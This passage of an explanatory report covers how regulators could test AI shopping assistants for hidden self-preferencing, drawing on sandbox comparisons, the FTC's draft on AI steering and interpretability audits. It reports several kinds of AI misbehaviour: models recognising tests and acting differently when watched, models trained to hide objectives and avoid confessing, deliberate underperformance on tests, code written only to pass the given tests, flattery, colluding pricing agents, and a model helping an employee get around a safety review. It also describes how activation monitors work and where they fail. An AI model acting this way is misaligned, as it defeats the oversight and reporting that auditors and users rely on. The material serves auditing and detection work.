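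These methods are less novel than they may sound in court. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that they are formally equivalent to techniques from adaptive designs, which medical researchers use for clinical trials that change midway. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a version for tests in which AI models grade the answers. People check a share of the grades, and the procedure uses earlier results to choose which ones. This version could suit a test for manipulation, where human grading is expensive.

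### What a sandbox can leave out

A company may offer a sandbox, a controlled copy or simulation of its marketplace, instead of the live system. Oxera's *The reality gap* argues that a perfect copy is usually impractical. Rankings on a real marketplace depend on live advertising auctions, changing prices and users' reactions, and privacy rules may require the company to replace real customers with synthetic ones. Oxera proposes measuring statistically how far the sandbox differs from the live marketplace. As an economic consultancy, it has a commercial interest in that solution.

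The proposal uses feature importance, a measure of how strongly a factor such as price, seller reputation or platform ownership predicts a product's rank. In Oxera's invented example, platform ownership scores 0.35 on the live marketplace and 0.05 in the sandbox. An expert who tested only the sandbox would conclude that ownership barely predicts rank, even though it is the strongest predictor on the live marketplace.

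The gap shows that the sandbox doesn't reproduce something important about the live rankings. It doesn't show what is missing or that the company removed it on purpose. The sandbox might lack the advertising auction, or contain too few house-brand products for ownership to predict much. The importance score of 0.35 doesn't prove self-preferencing either. House brands may rank higher because they arrive faster, and an importance score alone usually doesn't show whether a factor raises or lowers a product's rank.

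Oxera says that if the main predictors match, both sides can have more confidence in the sandbox. That is reasonable, but two scores of 0.35 would not rule out several problems. Ownership could help batteries and hurt chargers in one environment and do the reverse in the other. Both analyses could omit delivery speed. The sandbox could match today's marketplace but not the one shoppers used in March. Oxera recommends separate analyses for product categories and for combinations of factors, such as ownership together with a promotion, which would catch some of these problems.

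Experts should also use the same method and features in both environments. Otherwise the choice of method could create or hide a gap, similar to the problem Rawal and colleagues found with mimics of Amazon's ranking.

A sandbox is most useful for experiments that would be impossible on the live site. Once the scores match reasonably well, the expert can switch the ownership label on thousands of products and measure how their ranks change. The results would be much better evidence of what causes the ranking than either importance score.

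### Systems that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that a sandbox full of synthetic customers is a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model often stated that it was in a test, and the company expected that it also recognised tests without saying so.

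The problem has persisted in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the absence of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

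An ordinary question about batteries doesn't look much like a test. Two listings that are identical except for the brand name look more like one, because few shoppers would paste them into a chat. An expert can mix test conversations with real ones from the company's logs and ask the model to identify the tests. If it does no better than guessing, the results are less likely to be due to the model recognising that it was being tested, although it may not report everything it recognises.

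Evaluation awareness usually weakens a company's evidence more than a regulator's. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a test that finds bias probably understates it, and a test that finds none may not show how the model treats real shoppers. A very contrived scenario could instead overstate bias, because the model might treat it as fiction and answer less carefully than it would answer a real customer.

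The company may recognise the test too. It might correct the assistant after the first complaint, which regulators should welcome, or it might treat the regulator's queries differently from everyone else's, which would itself be serious. The regulator can check whether it was treated differently by comparing its results with the answers ordinary shoppers received to similar questions on the same dates. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that a provider cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

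For the same reason, a regulator should collect some of the assistant's answers before it announces an investigation. If the house brand wins 58% of those early trials and 50% of the trials in a later supervised test, the drop doesn't prove bad faith. The company's change records should show whether it updated the assistant between the two tests, and why.

### A record that can survive a challenge

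An expert can answer most of these objections only with material saved at the time of the test.

| What to save | What it should include | The objection it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights if available, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, or otherwise the exact version name | The expert tested another model |
| Configuration | Temperature, system prompt, serving software, hardware, search tools, and the versions of the catalogue and ranking code | The expert's settings caused the result |
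| Prompts | Every question in order, with the account history and the products the search supplied | The expert chose unusual questions or customers |
| Full outputs | Every answer, including refusals, errors and trials left out of the analysis | The expert kept only the bad answers |
| Dates | The time of each query and any known updates | The assistant has changed since then |
| Analysis plan | The main question, sample size, stopping rule and treatment of clustering, all fixed before the first query, plus a log of later changes | The expert kept testing until something turned up |

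An outsider can't fill in every row, because the company controls the weights and much of the configuration. Outsiders can still save their prompts, answers and dates, and check before and after the test whether the model has changed. If an endpoint returns token probabilities, they can run the one-letter check every hour, which Chauvin and colleagues estimate would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

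As early as its powers allow, the regulator should seek a preservation order covering the model, system prompts, ranking code, product catalogue and logs for the dates at issue. If the marketplace rents its model, the regulator should also seek an order against the developer. The marketplace can keep updating the live assistant as long as it keeps a working copy of the old one.

Storing the model itself is not a great burden. The model in the Feynman experiment has 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A large marketplace's catalogue and logs could take up far more, so the order should specify which product categories it covers.

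## Can interpretability show what a model is aiming at?

An expert with a preserved copy of the assistant can also study its activations for a goal that shoppers don't know about. Few of the rules discussed so far require a regulator to prove such a goal. But in July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory of deception that depends on what a company makes its AI system pursue.

### Undisclosed objectives as deception

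On 1 July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed statement about companies that may be manipulating their AI systems against consumers' reasonable expectations. The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI products to give the best answer they can because companies have marketed them that way, so a company misleads consumers if it quietly makes its system pursue something else. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the central passage, which is about companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives".

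The FTC wrote mostly about ideology. A December 2025 executive order had told it to address state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs, and it singles out Colorado's AI law. But the theory also covers other undisclosed objectives, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), so a hidden preference for house-brand batteries could be covered. A company could avoid liability by disclosing the objective prominently enough to change what consumers expect, but a line in its terms of service would not be enough.

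The draft treats hallucinations differently because they result from the limits of the technology rather than a decision to steer. Two companies' assistants could therefore give the same bad advice, and only one company would be liable. A regulator using this theory would have to show where the advice came from, which an outside test often can't do.

The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that the theory assumes a neutral model that does not exist. They point out that a chatbot needs further training after it has learned to predict text, and that every step of that training involves a choice. They accept that accuracy makes sense for a program that diagnoses disease, or for a single fact in a chatbot's answer, but think it makes no sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar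 criticism in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

The objection is sound against any attempt to prove steering by comparing a finished chatbot with an "unaltered" version. It also means that an interpretability researcher can't expect to find an honest model underneath the steered one. It matters much less for the batteries, because a paired test compares how the assistant treats two identical products, and nobody has to say what a neutral model would have recommended. Likewise, an expert who deletes a line from the system prompt measures what that line changed, whether or not the assistant was neutral without it.

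Critics also argue that the FTC would be policing speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The R Street Institute shares the agency's worry about state AI laws but opposes this part of the plan in its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026). Shopping advice is the easiest case for the FTC. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) criticise most of the draft but concede that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, as an unlabelled advertisement in search results can be.

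The ACLU (2026) complains that the FTC offers no evidence that consumers expect AI systems to ignore anti-discrimination laws. The same gap could appear in a commercial case if the regulator had no survey or advertisement showing what shoppers expected.

On 31 August, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed. No final version is known to have appeared by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads section 5, which a court could read differently.

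### Reading a signal and removing it

As a language model reads a product listing, each of its layers produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. To build a probe (a simple classifier) that reads brand ownership from that list, an expert might record the activations for 2,000 listings, half of them for house-brand products. A computer then finds a set of weights w and a constant b for which

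w · h + b

is positive when the activation h comes from a house-brand listing and negative otherwise. The dot means that each number in h is multiplied by the matching weight and the results are added. The expert checks the probe on listings that she left out of its training.

If the probe is right 98% of the time, she has shown that the activations contain information about who owns the brand. But an impartial assistant could give the same result, because it has to read the brand name to repeat it to the shopper. A probe measures only what information a model represents, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) separates that question from how the information influences the model's output.

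To learn about influence, she has to change the activation and see what happens. If v is the probe's direction w scaled to length 1, she can replace h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of the activation that lies along v. With only two numbers, if h is (5, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 7 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe gets the same score from every activation treated this way, so it can no longer tell the two groups apart. She lets the model finish its answer from the altered activation and runs the paired test again.

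If removing the ownership signal lowers the house brand's share of wins from 58% to 51%, but removing random directions of the same size leaves it near 58%, the signal was probably helping to cause the preference. If the share stays at 58% without the ownership signal, the model either wasn't using that signal or holds the same information somewhere else. The probe's accuracy is 98% in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the signal affects the preference.

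The drop needs a margin of error, like any other test result. If each condition has a separate sample with an effective size of 345, the 95% interval for a 7-point drop runs from just below 0 to about 14 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With an effective size of 2,000 for each condition, the interval runs from about 4 to 10 points.

She can also amplify the signal by adding a multiple of v. The result is weaker evidence of what the deployed assistant does, because a large enough multiple might make an impartial model praise the house brand, much as a new line in its system prompt would. Removing the signal is more informative, provided the model can still compare prices and answer ordinary questions afterwards.

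A probe also requires the expert to know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the features, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The dictionary usually has more features than the activation has numbers, because models seem to store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

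The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is active and gives it a label, such as "products sold by the platform". The label is a guess about a correlation, so the expert still has to remove the feature and rerun the paired test.

### Translating activations into sentences

Newer tools produce explanations that a judge could read. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, which for a single description z is

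‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation.

Nothing in this formula rewards a description for being true. Suppose a shopper asks for cheap batteries. The description "wants the lowest price" gives an error of 4, and "a student who wants the lowest price" gives an error of 3, perhaps because "student" helps the second model judge how much the price matters. Training then favours the description that includes "student", even though nobody mentioned one.

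Such inventions are common enough to be a serious problem in court. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that these tools make verifiably false statements about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not reduce the rate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false statements became more frequent as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more useful for making predictions, so they mix real information with invented detail. An investigator can read the conversation to check whether a student was invented, but she has no similar way to check a phrase like "wants to increase the store's profit".

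A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. If the description includes the word "battery" and the store's name, the activation probably concerns both, but that doesn't establish whether the store's name affected the recommendation.

The tools are improving. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether these autoencoders could reveal knowledge a model had not expressed, detect that a hint had misled it, and catch it silently making something up. The paper's changes to the method improved the results and reduced the number of false claims. Performance on all the tests rose early in training, but on some it could fall again if training went on too long.

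Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its own models. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that translating activations into text was proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can still use an unreliable monitor to choose which conversations a person should review, because a false alarm only takes up some of that person's time. When a regulator offers the same output as proof, no such review follows unless she adds one.

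### Searching for an objective that someone planted

Researchers can measure how well these techniques work by hiding an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, whether or not the answers were good, and then trained it to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that had not been told the objective found it. It also cites another study, in which teams that could only query models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

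Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, including subtle self-promotion, flattery and steering users into an emotional bond. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

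| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat.

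Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following them up. A court therefore has good reason to distrust a confession from a model whose activations an expert has altered.

Sparse autoencoders did better in some individual cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation helped it decide what to ask. However, it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best prompting tools. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the given tests. The autoencoder found relevant features, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

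A competition authority would have some advantages over this agent. It usually starts with a complaint, so it doesn't have to guess which of many possible behaviours to look for. The agent also reliably identified the behaviours closest to consumer protection just by chatting, since flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers.

The benchmark also makes the search look easier than it would be in a real case in other ways. The agent had ten guesses, while a regulator has to commit to a particular allegation. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the benchmark's narrow training may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually. The three best tools also require more control than a shopping site's chat window allows, so a regulator would need a suitable API or the preserved copy. Almost every method failed on the hardest models, which had learned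 from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

A preference for house-brand batteries might have arisen without anyone planting it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one example, Google's open model Gemma misread a line of code that picks a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error and other neutral names did not, so Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

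The researchers used thousands of such edits to evaluate interpretability tools. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result held for both models studied and for agents from three companies, and an overnight search for better settings did not change it.

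The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent had to guess at causes from things that appeared together, a weakness that probes share.

This is strong evidence against using a readout of a model's activations as proof of why it gave an answer. It isn't evidence against removing a signal and measuring the result. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded such interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Their own edits are a practical alternative for a regulator, since a full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

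Like the researchers, an expert witness should treat the measured effect of each edit as reliable but not the explanation built on it, since many explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out an important cause.

A model's written reasoning can omit or misrepresent the causes of its answers, so reading it may not spare a regulator this work. Researchers test such reasoning by asking a question with and without a planted hint, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer changes but its reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning omitted a real cause. Karvonen and colleagues also found reasoning that misrepresented the cause in ordinary conversations with no planted hints. The readers of the pricing agents' reasoning could not tell when steering had made the agents collude.

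A shopping assistant's reasoning would still be useful if it mentioned an instruction to put the house brand first, because the investigator could check the system prompt for that instruction.

Models can learn to report more accurately what causes their answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their answers, and the models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. But the researchers point out that anyone who can query a model can make the edit and check whether the answer changes.

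### What this could add to the battery case

Suppose the house brand wins 58% of the comparisons in the paired test, and the system prompt contains a line about promoting the company's own products. If deleting that line lowers the share to 50%, studying the activations would add little.

Suppose instead that the share falls only to 55%. The tester supplied both listings, so the catalogue search can't explain the remaining excess over 50%. The expert could then look for an ownership signal and remove it. If the share drops to 50%, the model itself has a preference that works through that signal. If removing the signal also brings the share to 50% while the line is still in the prompt, the line probably works through the same signal. The company could not fix the problem by deleting the line, which matters when a regulator decides what remedy to order.

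This evidence does not yet show that the assistant aims to sell house-brand products, because several other objectives could produce the same 58%. The assistant might favour whatever the platform owns, the product with the highest profit margin (if margins appear in the product data), or a brand name that appeared often in its training data. The expert can distinguish these objectives by testing cases in which they lead to different recommendations.

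| What the assistant favours | House brand against an identical rival, at today's margins | The same, but the rival earns the platform more | A new house brand with an unfamiliar name against an equally unfamiliar rival, at equal margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products the platform owns | House brand | House brand | New house brand |
| High margins | House brand | Rival | No preference |
| Familiar names | House brand | House brand | No preference |

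Real results will be less clear-cut, since an assistant can have more than one of these preferences. The distinction still matters in practice, because an assistant that favours high margins might harm shoppers without self-preferencing, if it promotes a rival's battery whenever that battery earns the platform more.

The word "aim" also implies more than a repeated choice, such as an assistant's habit of always picking the first listing. It would be more reasonable to say the assistant had an aim if it reached the same outcome by different routes, for example by recommending another house product when the batteries are out of stock, and by asking shoppers about the one feature on which the house brand does best. Interpretability would contribute most if it showed that removing one signal weakened all these behaviours together, because a separate paired test for each would not show that they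 had a common cause. That finding would answer a company's claim that each behaviour was a separate accident.

### The model's objective and the company's intent

Even convincing evidence that a model aims at something would not show that its developers intended it. For example, if a company trained a model by rewarding recommendations that shoppers rated highly, the model could learn to push the company's own brand because shoppers already knew it, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

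Suppose another company planned the same outcome and ended up with exactly the same weights. The two models would compute the same activations on the same input, so no probe, autoencoder or intervention could show which company had planned it. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote the training data, so they know that the behaviours in their models are deliberate. A regulator would have to use the company's records to find out whether it had planned the outcome.

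An instruction can also have effects that its author did not foresee. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because a line in the system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Proving that the line caused the behaviour does not prove that whoever wrote it wanted the safety review to fail.

The reverse can happen too. A manager might email engineers an order to make the assistant favour the house brand, and the training might not work. The email would be strong evidence of intent, but a careful test would find no preference, and intent without biased recommendations would not be enough to show a breach of Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act.

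All this still matters under the FTC's draft, which distinguishes deliberate steering from technical failure. The FTC would therefore have to show that the company chose the objective, though not whether it did so for profit or for politics. According to Szóka and colleagues, the draft declares a company's motives for deceiving consumers "irrelevant". They object that the agency has no power over speech without an economic motive, which would be easy to establish for a shop that recommends its own batteries.

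A finding about the model can indirectly help prove intent if the company knew about it. Developers that run monitors on their models' activations may have dated records of what those monitors flagged. If the company confirmed a flagged preference for the house brand and left the assistant unchanged, the regulator could argue that the company had adopted the preference as its own. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether their internal documents identify competing objectives and record decisions about steering. Following this advice will strengthen a company's defence if the preference was an accident, but will give the regulator much of its evidence if the preference was deliberate.
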